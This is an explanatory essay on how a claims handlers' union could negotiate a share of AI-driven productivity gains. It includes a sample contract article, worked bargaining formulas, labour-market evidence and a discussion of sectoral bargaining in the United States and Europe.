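Access to records lets the union check the results the office reports. If the contract lists the figures the office must provide each month, the union doesn't have to fight over each request for information. The contract can also let an outside accountant check confidential documents, such as supplier invoices.

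The contract should give the formula a fixed baseline and a worked example, so that an accountant who took no part in the talks could repeat the calculation. The formula also has to count gains that come from cutting jobs. If the office cut 146 jobs and kept its value added at $70m, profit would rise by $8.8m, but a bonus based only on the rise in value added would pay nothing. Subtracting basic pay from value added solves this, because the saved wages then count as part of the gain.

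A reopener keeps the deal from going badly out of date. Ontario hospital staff used one after a court overturned a law that had capped their raises at 1% a year. OPSEU/SEFPO's *Hospital Professionals are worth more* (2023) reports that an arbitrator awarded them a further 8.25% over three years. This reopener was effective because nobody could dispute that the law had been struck down, and because an arbitrator could impose a result. An AI reopener needs an equally visible trigger, such as the percentage of claims the system settles without a handler. It also needs a way to end the talks, because a no-strike clause may still bind the union while they continue.

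The employer could also avoid the formula by moving work out of the bargaining unit. Suppose the office sent 40% of its claims, and 400 jobs, to a non-union sister company. The unit's remaining value added would be $49.2m and its basic pay $36m, so the gain above the original $10m of profit would fall from $12m to $3.2m. The group would be just as well off, but the bonus pool would shrink by almost three-quarters. CUPE recommends also using existing bans on contracting out to stop employers from giving members' work to AI.

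Arbitration makes the other clauses enforceable if it is quick and the contract states how much the employer must pay for a breach. Without a stated amount, an arbitrator who finds that the office failed to give notice may struggle to work out how much money each handler lost, and may only order the office to give notice in future.

An end date protects both sides from a formula that turns out badly, though owners need the terms to last long enough to recover their investment. The contract should also specify what happens to any money still owed when it expires. In the United States, the duty to arbitrate generally ends with the contract, except for disputes over rights workers earned before it expired.

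### A sample clause for the claims office

A short article in the contract could cover all of this, but a lawyer would need to adapt it to local law and the contract's other terms.

1. An "AI system" is any software that drafts, predicts, recommends or decides using methods learned from data, such as a chatbot or a claims-scoring tool. It includes updates to software that the Office already uses.
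2. The Office will give the Union 60 days' written notice before it uses an AI system on live claims or extends one to new types of claim. It may test the system on closed claims during that time.
3. Each month the Office will give the Union figures for claims settled by type, claims settled without a handler, reopened claims, hours worked and AI charges. An accountant whom both sides choose will check the yearly figures. The accountant may see contracts with suppliers and insurers but will keep them confidential.
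4. By 31 March the Office will pay half of the previous year's gain in equal shares. The gain is value added, minus basic pay at the rates in force on signing, minus $10m, minus the yearly set-up cost in Schedule A. Those pay rates and the $10m will rise with consumer prices. A negative gain counts as zero.
5. Anyone whom the Office dismisses because of an AI system will keep an equal share for two years.
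6. If AI systems settle more than 45% of claims without a handler in any quarter, or the yearly gain falls below $3m, either side may reopen item 4. If they do not agree within 60 days, an arbitrator will set the new terms.
7. The Office will not move the unit's work to a contractor or a sister company without the Union's consent.
8. An arbitrator will hear any dispute over this article within 30 days and rule within another 30. If the Office uses an AI system without notice, it will pay staff $500,000 for each month until it complies. No management-rights clause overrides this article.
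9. This article lasts three years. An arbitrator may still rule afterwards on payments that staff earned during that time.

Item 4 uses pay rates from the signing date so that members don't pay for part of their own raises. If the formula subtracted current pay instead, a 3% raise would cost the office $1.8m and cut the bonus pool by $900,000. The system settles 30% of claims at the start, so the 45% threshold in item 6 leaves it room to improve. The $500,000 in item 8 is half of what the AI brings in each month.

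The table shows what the formula would pay in four cases, with prices unchanged.

| Case | Value added | Basic pay | Set-up cost | Gain | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output grows | $82m | $60m | none | $12m | $6,000 |
| Output grows, but insurers win lower fees | $78m | $60m | none | $8m | $4,000 |
| Output grows after costly preparation | $82m | $60m | $7m | $5m | $2,500 |
| Same output, 146 people dismissed | $70m | $51.2m | none | $8.8m | $4,400 |

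In the last case, the 146 former employees share the payment with the 854 who remain. Each former employee would receive less than half of the $10,000 a year they would lose even if they moved straight into their next-best job, so the union would still need to negotiate severance pay.

The owners would keep their original $10m, recover the set-up cost and receive half of everything beyond that. They would probably object most to item 7, because moving work elsewhere is their best alternative to a deal. The union could let them move it, as long as the formula still counted that work's value added and pay. The office could then lower its costs by outsourcing but not avoid the payment that way.

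## How a large labour supply limits the bargain

The sample clause splits the gain evenly, which would pay each worker $6,000 a year. The bargaining formula also gives an even split when staff could earn $50,000 elsewhere and the office could earn nothing without them. Both assumptions weaken when many people want the same work or when AI can do it, and the union may then be unable to win the clause at all.

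### When members' next-best jobs get worse

A worker's fallback depends on how long it takes to find another job as well as on what that job pays. Suppose claims handlers who left the office could earn $1,000 a week elsewhere. If they needed two weeks to find work, they would earn $50,000 in the first year. If other insurers had stopped hiring because of AI and the search took 12 weeks, they would earn $40,000. With an even split, the formula for a one-year contract now gives, per worker:

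w = $40,000 + 0.5 × ($82,000 − $40,000) = $61,000

Pay is $5,000 lower than the $66,000 the union could have won before, and profit rises from $16m to $21m, even though nothing has changed inside the office. The use of AI at other employers has eliminated most of the $6,000 raise that the office's own AI made possible.

David Blanchflower and Andrew Oswald found this pattern across whole economies. *The Wage Curve* (1994) used data on nearly four million people in 16 countries to compare places with high and low unemployment. Similar workers earned less where unemployment was higher, with an elasticity of about −0.1. If local unemployment doubled from 4% to 8%, a $60,000 salary would therefore be about 7% lower, or $56,000. A later review by Peter Nijkamp and Jacques Poot corrected for journals' tendency to publish striking results and reduced the elasticity to about −0.07, which would make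 the salary $57,200.

Bargaining is one explanation of the wage curve. Another is that employers pay extra to discourage staff from quitting or slacking, and need to pay less when jobs are hard to find. The curve may also understate the threat from AI, because claims handlers could find it much harder to get another job even if general unemployment barely rose.

A union can raise the fallback itself. A benefit of $400 for each week of the job search would increase it from $40,000 to $44,800, and negotiated pay from $61,000 to $63,400. Training that members could use at other employers would also raise the fallback. The union can also sign a long contract while other jobs are still plentiful, since a fixed rate of $66,000 does not fall when the fallback does. The office would want freedom to cut jobs in exchange, because it would be paying more than the going rate for years.

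The union can track changes in the fallback by asking the office how many people apply for each vacancy and how quickly it fills them, and by asking former members how long they took to find work.

### When the employer can hire someone else

Plentiful labour also improves the employer's fallback. The office could not recruit 1,000 claims handlers at once in a tight market, but in a slack one it might find them at $50,000 each. It might also have to spend $60,000 training each newcomer, in line with Kline and colleagues' estimate that replacing an experienced worker costs about a year of a new hire's pay. Spread over five years, training would add $12,000 a year, so each replacement would cost $62,000 a year and the office would make $20m without its present staff.

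The formula would put those staff's pay at $56,000 if they could still earn $50,000 elsewhere, but at $51,000 if they could earn only $40,000. The lower figure is $9,000 less than they earned before the AI, although the office now earns $12,000 more per head.

A simpler way to write the formula is

w = w₀ + β(c − w₀)

where c is the most the office would pay a worker before an alternative became cheaper. Here c is $62,000, and pay ends up halfway between that ceiling and the fallback.

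AI can lower the ceiling by helping newcomers get good at the job sooner. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents and found that access to an AI assistant increased the problems they resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced agents improved in speed and quality, while the most experienced gained little. If an assistant like this halved the cost of training a claims handler, c would fall to $56,000 and pay to $48,000.

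The law affects how real this threat is. American employers may permanently replace workers who strike over pay, but Canada has barred employers in federally regulated industries from using replacement workers during most strikes since June 2025. The ban applies to TELUS, whose call-centre staff settled in 2026. But it restricts only the use of people, so it probably would not stop a company from letting software handle more calls during a strike.

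### When AI can do the whole job

If an AI service can settle claims from start to finish, nobody at the office can earn more than the cost of the service plus the cost of switching to it. Suppose a supplier charges $50 a claim and each handler settles 1,050 claims a year. The service would then cost $52,500 a year to do one handler's work. If switching costs $20m, or $4,000 per worker per year over five years, the most a handler can earn is $56,500 a year.

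The ceiling falls as the supplier's price falls. At $30 a claim it would be $35,500, less than the $40,000 that handlers could earn elsewhere, so no rate of pay would suit both sides. The table shows all these cases with an even split and value added of $82m.

| Workers' fallback | The office's alternative | Most the office would pay | Negotiated pay | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | None | $82,000 | $66,000 | $16m |
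| $40,000 | None | $82,000 | $61,000 | $21m |
| $50,000 | New staff | $62,000 | $56,000 | $26m |
| $40,000 | New staff | $62,000 | $51,000 | $31m |
| $40,000 | New staff trained with AI | $56,000 | $48,000 | $34m |
| $40,000 | AI at $50 a claim | $56,500 | $48,250 | $33.8m |
| $40,000 | AI at $30 a claim | $35,500 | No deal | $46.5m |

A contract can make switching to AI more expensive. If the office had promised $60,000 in severance to anyone it dismissed, the ceiling at $30 a claim would rise by $12,000 to $47,500, which would again leave room for a deal, at $43,750. If the AI's errors cost the office $5 a claim more than the handlers' errors, it could pay each handler another $5,250 before switching became cheaper.

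These protections cover only the office's own decision to switch. A new company with no staff and no severance to pay could buy the same AI and charge insurers much less than $100 a claim. The office would then have to cut its fees or lose the work, and its value added would fall whatever the contract required. Policyholders might gain from cheaper claims handling, which is a fair argument against a contract that delays the change for long.

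### When higher pay costs jobs

Even where a union can win a raise, the employer may respond by employing fewer people. Alfred Marshall, and later John Hicks, worked out when that response is large. The Hicks–Marshall rules say that a raise costs more jobs when:

- customers buy much less if the price rises;
- the employer can easily use something else instead of labour;
- the supply of that substitute can grow without becoming much more expensive;
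- pay is a large part of total cost.

AI most directly affects the middle two. A supplier can sell the same software to one more office at little extra cost, though a shortage of computing power could raise the price.

If the substitute's price stays constant and the employer passes higher costs on to customers, the elasticity of labour demand is

η = (1 − s)σ + sε

where s is the share of pay in total cost, σ measures how easily the employer can replace labour and ε how strongly customers respond to price. Pay was $60m of the claims office's $80m in costs before the AI, so s is 0.75. The table shows roughly what a 10% raise would do to its 1,000 jobs.

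| Customers' response (ε) | Ease of replacing labour (σ) | Elasticity (η) | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.1 | 110 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 240 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 300 |

Because pay makes up so much of the cost here, insurers' ability to move their claims to another office threatens jobs more than easy automation does. Hicks added that a large share of pay in total cost makes job losses worse only if customers' sensitivity to price (ε) is greater than the ease of replacing workers with software (σ). Where software replaces people easily but customers hardly react to price, a small group of workers can be more vulnerable than a large one.

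The formula applies to a firm that sets its prices to cover its costs. An office with a large surplus can instead pay for a raise out of profit and keep every worker who still brings in more than they cost.

The form of payment also affects hiring. A higher wage raises the cost of every additional worker, so some jobs stop being worthwhile for the employer. The sample clause instead pays workers half of a gain calculated after basic pay. If the office hires someone who adds $70,000 at a basic rate of $60,000, the gain rises by $10,000 and the owners keep $5,000, so the hire is still worthwhile. A union that worries about jobs therefore has a reason to take more of its money as a share of the gain and less as a raise.

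### People outside the office

*The Insider–Outsider Theory of Employment and Unemployment* (Lindbeck and Snower, 1988) explains why employers do not hire the unemployed, the outsiders, at lower pay. Current staff, the insiders, are expensive to replace because the employer must recruit and train newcomers, and the remaining staff may refuse to help them. Insiders can therefore push their pay above what outsiders would accept, by up to the cost of replacing an insider.

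At the claims office, suppose 100 outsiders would each work for $45,000 and add $55,000 to the office's value added. If the contract sets a minimum of $61,000, the office will not hire them. The owners miss out on $1m a year in possible profit, and 100 people miss out on jobs they wanted. A lower starting rate would let the office hire them, but it would also give managers a reason to replace experienced staff with recruits. In 2007, carmakers and the United Auto Workers agreed to much lower pay for new hires, and resentment of the gap helped cause the union's 2023 strike. New workers now reach the top rate in three years instead of eight.

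Job losses can make the conflict worse. Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers argued in 1986 that European unemployment had stayed high partly because unions bargained for the people who still had jobs. If the claims office shrinks to 850 people, those 850 will vote on the next contract, and they may prefer higher pay to rehiring the 150 who lost their jobs.

### When automation lowers pay across the economy

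The fallback of $50,000 is itself a wage that other employers pay, so the union also has to ask whether AI will lower pay in general. Automation removes tasks from workers, which lowers the demand for them, but it also makes production cheaper and raises output, which increases demand for the tasks they still do. In growth models that treat production as a set of tasks, a simple version of the result is

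w = [(1 − a) × Y/L]^(1/θ)

where a is the fraction of tasks that machines do, Y/L is output per worker and θ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Pay falls if the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks proportionally more than output per worker grows. If that fraction fell from 80% to 60%, output per worker would have to rise by a third just to keep pay level. If output rose by only 17%, as at the claims office, and θ were 0.5, pay would fall by about 23%.

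*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, uses a model of this kind to describe a race between automation and the accumulation of capital, such as computers and machines. AGI here means AI that can perform every task people can. In the model, wages may rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, but they collapse if those tasks run out. Wages can also fall earlier, when automation moves faster than investment and displaced people crowd into the remaining work.

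Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) examines the long run after AI can do all economically valuable work. Wages then approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income approaches zero. The AI service limited pay at the claims office in the same way, but here the limit applies to the whole economy and no switching cost raises it. Some people could still have jobs, and their pay might be decent while computing power was scarce.

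Others are more optimistic. In the growth model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026), AI replaces people in some tasks but raises the value of labour overall, so wages increase. Wages fall only if the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily employers can replace labour with AI, exceeds a threshold that Yango puts well above standard estimates. In a simple model of this type, where other capital is fixed and earns a third of income, the threshold is three. But the standard estimates come from earlier technology, and AI that can do more kinds of work should be easier to substitute for people.

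None of these models includes a union that can win a share of one firm's surplus. The claims union can use them mainly to judge how long its members' fallback will last.

### What has happened to hiring and pay so far

Philip Lane, chief economist of the European Central Bank (ECB), linked AI to bargaining power in a speech in Dublin in October 2026. According to WinFuture's *EZB-Chefökonom* (2026), euro-area inflation was twice the ECB's 2% target, yet wages had not risen in response. Lane said that low hiring left workers less able to demand compensation. AI's potential to replace some kinds of worker could weaken workers' position further, slow wage growth and reduce the labour share. But Lane also said that AI had not yet changed labour-market trends, so his remarks are a warning about a risk and only a possible explanation for weak pay.

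In March, Arce and Sondermann (2026), in the ECB's *Low unemployment, plenty of labour*, expected wage growth to slow despite near-record-low unemployment because of immigration and more people seeking work. Cyprus Mail's *Euro area wage growth to slow despite record low unemployment* (2026) adds that employers were less eager to hire and fewer workers were changing jobs. A union that looked only at the unemployment rate would have overestimated its members' options for other jobs.

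Ageing may eventually help workers by reducing the number of people available, and Sondermann (2026) notes in *The euro area labour markets* that its effects already show in the data. But a recession could hurt workers first. Lane (2026), in *AI and monetary policy*, warned in July that AI could increase job cuts in a downturn because it offers employers a substitute for labour. Members' fallback would then worsen just as the office had a stronger reason to replace them.

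Evidence of weak white-collar hiring is clearer in the United States, where The Japan Times (2025) reported a sharp slowdown in 2025. Over the year to September, the unemployment rate among Americans with four-year degrees rose by half a percentage point to 2.8%, while the rates at other levels of education rose little or not at all. Degree holders made up a record 25% of the unemployed, or more than 1.9 million people, partly because more Americans now have degrees.

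These figures do not show how much of the slowdown AI caused. Higher interest rates and heavy recruitment during the pandemic could also explain it. The number of people looking for work matters more to the union than the cause. White-collar jobs still seemed scarce a year later. The Burning Glass Institute's *In the news*, a list of press coverage of its labour-market research, includes an October 2026 Business Insider headline about white-collar business thriving while jobs "dry up".

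Workers without degrees have done better. A September 2026 Wall Street Journal headline on the same list described their job market as among the best in years. A claims handler who could move into work that doesn't require a degree has a better fallback than the white-collar figures suggest.

Weaker hiring has not yet clearly lowered pay. According to EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber, ECB staff found no significant difference in wage growth since 2019 between American occupations in which AI could easily replace workers and those in which it could not. Employment growth did differ. Employers may be cutting recruitment first because they can do so without affecting current staff, whose pay changes slowly.

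### The dispute over young workers

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's payroll study is the best-known evidence that AI is reducing entry-level hiring. Guy Lichtinger and Seyed Hosseini found a similar pattern in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), which followed 62 million American workers at 285,000 firms. From early 2023, firms that adopted generative AI employed fewer juniors relative to other firms, while senior employment kept growing. The relative decline in junior employment came from slower hiring, with no increase in departures.

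Firms that adopt AI may differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring. In an earlier version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing occupations within the same firm. This controls for anything that affects the whole firm equally, such as a fall in sales, but not for a reason to cut junior posts in one occupation, such as having hired too many young programmers in 2021.

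Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found no discernible disruption in the overall mix of American occupations 33 months after ChatGPT's release. This is consistent with the payroll study, because a large change for a small age group can barely affect the total. The Danish finding that encouraging chatbot use made no difference to young people's employment is harder to reconcile with the payroll study, unless employers are cutting back because they expect better AI.

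In the short run, fewer entry-level jobs mean more applicants for each vacancy, which strengthens the employer's bargaining position. Later, they could lead to a shortage of experienced handlers, because too few juniors were trained to replace those now retiring. Current members would benefit from that shortage, provided AI could not do the senior work by then.

### When the remaining workers are scarce

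When AI does most of a job, the people who do the rest can become very valuable, because the employer cannot finish the work without them. Suppose an AI service settles all but the most complicated claims, 150 handlers settle those, and the insurers insist that one office do both. If $62m remains after paying for the service, and the office would earn nothing without the handlers, an even split would give each handler about $232,000.

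The 150 would earn that only if nobody else could do the work. The 850 former colleagues who lost their jobs know the business, and some could learn to handle complicated claims. If they would take the job for $60,000, and training each of them cost $5,000 a year, the office would pay no more than $65,000 and the 150 would settle for about $57,500. A bottleneck therefore raises pay only where skills are rare or something else limits entry.

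Laws sometimes limit who may do a job. Since 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified health professional to decide whether a health insurer may refuse to cover treatment as medically unnecessary. This protects work for those professionals but not for ordinary claims staff. Texas and Florida license insurance adjusters, but a newcomer can qualify within weeks, so the licence does little to raise pay.

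Employers that cannot move, such as ports and hospitals, also have a weaker fallback, though they can still hire local replacements or install machines.

### Controlling who may do the work

Some unions have limited the supply of labour directly. Before 1934, foremen on the Pacific docks picked men each morning from a crowd, and anyone who complained might not be picked again. After a long strike that year, the dockers won a hiring hall. The union and the employers ran it jointly, but the union chose the dispatchers. The hall shared work among registered men, and the two sides controlled how many people could register. This control, together with machines that multiplied each docker's output, helps explain why full-time registered dockers are so well paid today.

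American construction unions have used apprenticeships to control how many workers enter the trade. Committees of union and employer representatives decide how many apprentices to admit, and contracts often limit the number for each qualified worker. Employers get workers with reliable skills, whom they might not train themselves for fear that a rival would hire them away. Customers pay more when the committees admit too few apprentices.

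When a union restricts entry to a trade, the people kept out lose the most. Many construction unions excluded Black workers for decades, often by favouring members' relatives. In 1986 the Supreme Court upheld a court order that set a 29% non-white membership goal for a New York sheet-metal workers' union, which had discriminated in recruitment and apprenticeship admissions. Since 1947 American law has also banned the closed shop, in which an employer may hire only union members. Unions may still run hiring halls if they refer members and non-members to jobs on equal terms.

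A union can also keep control of an occupation that technology has made unnecessary. New York's newspaper printers had long controlled who could set type. In 1974, those at the Times and the Daily News accepted computerised typesetting in return for lifetime job guarantees. The guarantees protected the printers, but their control of the trade was worth little once journalists could set type from their own keyboards.

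The claims union would be in a similar position. A hiring hall could stop the office from finding cheaper handlers, but an AI supplier could still serve rival offices. To keep that competition from lowering its members' pay, the union would need an industry-wide agreement that held those offices to the same terms.

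## Bargaining for a whole industry

Suppose the claims office pays its handlers $66,000 and a rival with the same AI pays $55,000. Handlers at both offices settle 1,050 claims a year, so each claim costs about $63 in pay at the claims office and $52 at the rival. The rival can undercut the usual $100 fee by $10 and still earn as much per claim as the claims office does at full price. If the claims office matched the lower price, its profit would fall from $16m to $5.5m, and its managers would fight the union's next demand much harder.

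If both offices had to pay the same, the rival would lose that advantage. They would still compete on speed, accuracy and how well they used the AI. The Center for Labor and Just Economy's *Model State Sectoral Bargaining Law* (2026), a proposal from Harvard, adds that employers would have less reason to resist a union, because signing a contract would no longer make them uncompetitive.

Bargaining for the whole industry also puts fewer jobs at risk. Under the labour-demand formula, a 10% raise at one office eliminates 240 of its 1,000 jobs if insurers can easily switch offices and software is a poor substitute for staff. If every office gives the same raise, insurers can't save money by switching, and the loss falls to about 50. Where software replaces people easily, the loss falls only from 300 to 110, because an industry agreement protects workers much less from software than from lower-paid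 workers at other offices.

### Patterns, sectoral agreements and extension

In pattern bargaining, a union picks the employer most likely to accept good terms, signs a contract there and presents it to the others as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The classic case is the American car industry, where Ford and Chrysler followed GM in 1950. Each firm still signs its own contract, so the pattern reaches only firms where the union has members. According to Equitable Growth's *U.S. workers need sectoral bargaining now more than ever*, the Midwest has lost more than 200,000 car jobs since the start of the century, while the less unionised and lower-paid South has gained more than 60,000. Common standards would have removed one reason for firms to move south, but they could not have saved all the Midwestern jobs, since most of those did not reappear in the South.

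Sectoral bargaining produces a single agreement for an industry. In Germany, a union usually negotiates with an employers' association for one industry in one region. The agreement binds the association's members, and those firms generally apply it to nearly all their staff, including workers who don't belong to the union. Firms outside the association can pay less.

Legal extension closes that gap by making the agreement binding on firms that took no part in the talks. France extends its agreements almost automatically. Only 10.8% of French workers belong to a union, but agreements cover 99.9%, according to *Collective Bargaining, Unions, and the Wage Structure* (Jäger, Naidu and Schoefer, 2025). About two-thirds of OECD countries allow some form of extension.

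| Country or group | Share of workers under a collective agreement |
|---|---|
| United States, private sector (2025) | 6.8% |
| United States, all workers (2025) | 11.2% |
| Germany | A little under 50% |
| Average of the countries Jäger and colleagues compare | 62% |
| France (2018) | 99.9% |
| Belgium and Italy | Effectively 100% |

The American figures come from the Economic Policy Institute's *Workers’ resolve drives increase in unionization in 2025*, which puts public-sector coverage at 36.4%. Private-sector coverage is low even though 43% of non-union workers say they would vote for a union. American unions have to win majority support one workplace at a time, often against the employer's resistance. The institute also calculates that workers under a union contract earn 12.8% more than their non-union peers, which is good for members but also suggests how large a cost advantage a non-union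 rival might have.

A union of claims workers that tried to set a contract pattern for its industry would probably find that most rival offices have no union. Ramamurti's *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI* cites Brookings research showing that the industries most exposed to AI have unusually few union members.

### What wider agreements have done to pay

Jäger and colleagues used wage surveys from 18 countries in Europe and North America. For each country, they estimated how much more workers covered by collective agreements earn than similar uncovered workers, which kinds of workers are covered, and how much the agreements affect pay elsewhere. They then calculated how widely wages would vary at other levels of coverage.

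Pay is much more equal in countries where agreements cover more people, but the direct effect on covered workers' pay explains little of this pattern. Agreements may also raise pay at firms outside them, or countries with wide coverage may have other policies that narrow pay gaps. The three economists say better evidence is needed to tell these explanations apart. They cite a more direct study of Denmark's move towards local bargaining, which found that centralised bargaining had narrowed pay gaps more.

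This evidence is only indirectly relevant to how AI gains are divided, because it concerns pay gaps between workers. Those gaps could narrow even while owners took a larger share of what firms earn.

*Automation and occupational wage trends*, an OECD working paper, is closer to the claims union's problem. It covers 15 OECD countries and the 50 American states from the 1980s onwards, and ranks occupations by "routine task intensity", or how much of the work consists of repeated tasks that a machine could do. Bargaining coverage made more difference to pay growth in highly routine occupations, such as office clerks, than in less routine ones. The highly routine occupations also lost coverage faster when it declined nationally, so their relative pay fell.

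Earnings in highly routine American occupations fell behind those in low-paid occupations up to 2015. The paper estimates that they might have kept pace if union coverage had stayed at its 1984 level. But it also finds that protecting pay may increasingly reduce these occupations' share of employment. These findings are associations, and imports or political changes could have reduced both union coverage and clerks' pay. The findings also predate generative AI, which can do work that is much less routine.

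### Why the most productive firms keep more

An industry rate has to suit firms that have gained a lot from AI and firms that have gained almost nothing, so it tends to follow the average. Sweden took this furthest from the 1950s to the early 1980s, when national federations of unions and employers negotiated pay centrally. The unions' solidarity wage policy, which their economists Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner designed, sought equal pay for equal work whatever the employer's profit. Weak firms had to improve or close, and public retraining schemes helped their staff move to stronger firms. Strong firms paid less than they could afford, which left them money to expand.

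By the 1970s, many union members resented the profits that this restraint left with the owners. Meidner proposed that large firms give union-controlled funds new shares worth a fifth of their profits each year. Parliament passed a much weaker version in 1983, but a centre-right government abolished it in the early 1990s, leaving the unions with no lasting way to recover the profits they had given up through wage restraint.

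The same thing could happen to the claims union. Suppose the industry has ten offices that were identical before AI. Value added then rises by 17% at the claims office and by 2.5% at each of the other nine, an average of about 4%. An industry agreement raises pay by 4% everywhere, from $60,000 to $62,400.

| | Claims office | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in value added | $12m | $1.75m |
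| Cost of the 4% raise | $2.4m | $2.4m |
| Profit before | $10m | $10m |
| Profit after | $19.6m | $9.35m |

Workers at the claims office receive $2.4m of its $12m gain, or 20%, but workers across all ten offices receive $24m of the total $27.75m gain, or 86%. The agreement therefore favors both workers in the industry as a whole and the owners of its most successful firm.

Members at the claims office would do better bargaining alone, where an even split could win them $6,000. But they have to choose before they know how much each office will gain from AI. If theirs turned out to be one of the other nine, an even split would raise their pay by only $875. An industry agreement therefore works partly as insurance against that outcome.

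### Company top-ups and opening clauses

Most countries with sectoral bargaining let firms pay more than the industry rate, and many firms do. Jäger and colleagues report that the typical gap between actual pay and the agreed minimum ranges from about 13% in the metal industry of one German state to about 78% in the Spanish metal industry. A broader study of Germany found that 43% of employers with an agreement paid above it, by an average of 4.4%.

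A top-up of that size would add about $2,750 to pay at the claims office. Alternatively, the union could negotiate for half of the $9.6m left after the industry raise, using a formula like the one in the sample clause.

| Terms at the claims office | Extra per worker | Workers' part of the $12m | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry raise only | $2,400 | 20% | $19.6m |
| Industry raise and a 4.4% top-up | $5,150 | 43% | $16.9m |
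| Industry raise and half of the remaining gain | $7,200 | 60% | $14.8m |
| Even split without an industry agreement | $6,000 | 50% | $16m |

However, the local union may have little power to win a top-up. German unions cannot strike over matters in an agreement while it is in force, and works council members may not call strikes at all. Many employers therefore set top-ups at whatever they think they need to pay to attract and keep staff. If AI makes other jobs scarce, they can offer less. A claims union would want the industry agreement itself to require local talks about productivity gains, with arbitration if the talks fail.

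The agreement should also specify what happens to pay above the industry minimum when that minimum rises. Suppose the minimum is $57,000 and an office pays $60,000. A 4% rise takes the minimum to $59,280. A German employer could usually keep paying $60,000, because that would still be above the minimum. Agreements in Austria and Belgium may instead raise actual pay by 4%, which would give each worker another $2,400.

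Opening clauses, the opposite of top-ups, let a firm in difficulty pay less than the industry rate under agreed conditions. They have spread in Germany since the mid-1990s. An office with only $2m in annual profit and no gains from AI would lose $400,000 a year after a 4% raise, and a temporary exemption might save its jobs. Jäger and colleagues say researchers do not yet know how these clauses affect pay or job security. Unions should at least insist on seeing the accounts and on an end date, or an office could claim it can't afford the raise while spending heavily on AI.

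### The American proposals of 2026

An American union can ask several employers to bargain together, as some employers do in construction and entertainment, but any of them may refuse. Lynn Rhinehart explains in *Building Toward Sectoral Bargaining* (2026) that only Congress could change this. She was formerly the top lawyer at the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation.

Left-leaning research groups make most of the arguments for a new law in response to AI. In *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition*, published by the Center for American Progress in October 2026, Aurelia Glass argues that collective bargaining helps workers keep their jobs or find new ones when technology changes. Glass adds that high union membership has not always been enough, and that sectoral bargaining can help when it isn't.

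The Center for American Progress' *4 Things To Know About Sectoral Bargaining* explains that workers would keep their coverage as firms opened and closed, and employers would gain less from contracting work out or restructuring to avoid union pay. If the claims office sent 400 jobs to a sister company, for example, the sister company would owe the same basic pay. The think tank estimates that sectoral bargaining could nearly triple the share of Americans under a union contract, though that would be only about half the average in the countries Jäger and colleagues compare. Many of the newly covered workers would get only a minimum rate, with no claim on their own employer's gains.

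The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, by Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders, followed on 30 November. It argues that workers are the best judges of how AI affects their jobs and need unions to win protection. It urges lawmakers to strengthen bargaining through bills such as the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act, which would ban compulsory anti-union meetings, strengthen protection against retaliation, and fine employers and company officers who break labour law.

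The PRO Act would make it easier to organise the claims office's rivals, which pattern bargaining requires, though it would not create sectoral bargaining. The institute's examples of what unions have already won from employers over AI are limits on surveillance and protection against displacement, neither of which gives workers a share of the financial gains.

Others want to let the states experiment. Federal labour law blocks states from setting up sectoral bargaining for the private-sector workers it covers. Patrick Oakford's November paper for the Roosevelt Institute, *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, proposes that Congress make an exception for bargaining with several employers over AI and related technology. Rhinehart warned in September that loosening federal control in general would also let states hostile to unions weaken them, and that Republicans fully control more states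 than Democrats do. Oakford's exception is narrower, so it should carry less of that risk. Rhinehart would instead have the National Labor Relations Board order joint bargaining whenever workers asked for it, unless an employer showed that it was impossible.

States can already pass sectoral bargaining laws for workers whom federal law leaves out, and Massachusetts, California and Illinois have done so for rideshare drivers. Under the model law from the Center for Labor and a Just Economy, a completed agreement would bind every employer in the sector, but a state could not apply that law to a private claims office today. Some states and cities also have standards boards, where workers, employers and government set minimum terms for an industry. PERI's *Raising Middle-Class Pay and Working Conditions through Sectoral Standards* proposes that these boards oversee the use of technology as well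 as pay.

### Objections and replies

Employers' most serious objection is that a common rate destroys jobs at weaker firms. Portugal sharply cut back legal extension during its debt crisis in 2011, and Hijzen and Martins used the change to study the effects of extension. They found that it had narrowed pay gaps among the lowest paid but had also reduced employment. Defenders can answer that workers may move to better firms, as Sweden intended, and that opening clauses can protect viable weaker firms. Neither answer helps much if the better firms are using AI to avoid hiring.

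A single rate can also fit local conditions badly. Italy's national agreements mostly set the same minimum in rich and poor regions, and researchers have found that many employers there pay less than the minimum. Spain and France have responded by giving company agreements priority over industry ones on some matters. This is more flexible, but if every firm may undercut the industry rate, the claims office is again competing with a rival that pays $55,000.

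Small firms have reason to worry about extension because large firms often dominate the employers' association and may accept high pay to raise their rivals' costs. Jäger and colleagues cite evidence from France that associations dominated by large firms have stronger incentives to raise wages. AI could make the tactic more attractive. The claims office could afford a 10% industry raise out of its $12m gain, while the other nine offices would each see their profit fall from $10m to $5.75m. Seats for small firms in the talks and lower starting rates would help, though lower rates would reopen the gap that the agreement was meant to close.

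Customers may also pay more than they would without an industry agreement. Suppose all the offices gain as much from AI as the claims office, and competition eventually pushes each office's profit back to $10m. If pay stays at $60,000, fees fall by about $11 a claim. If an industry agreement sets pay at $66,000, fees fall by less than $6, so insurers and their policyholders still gain, but about half as much. Supporters reply that sectoral standards reduce staff turnover and costly disputes and push firms to compete by becoming more productive. That could make up some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

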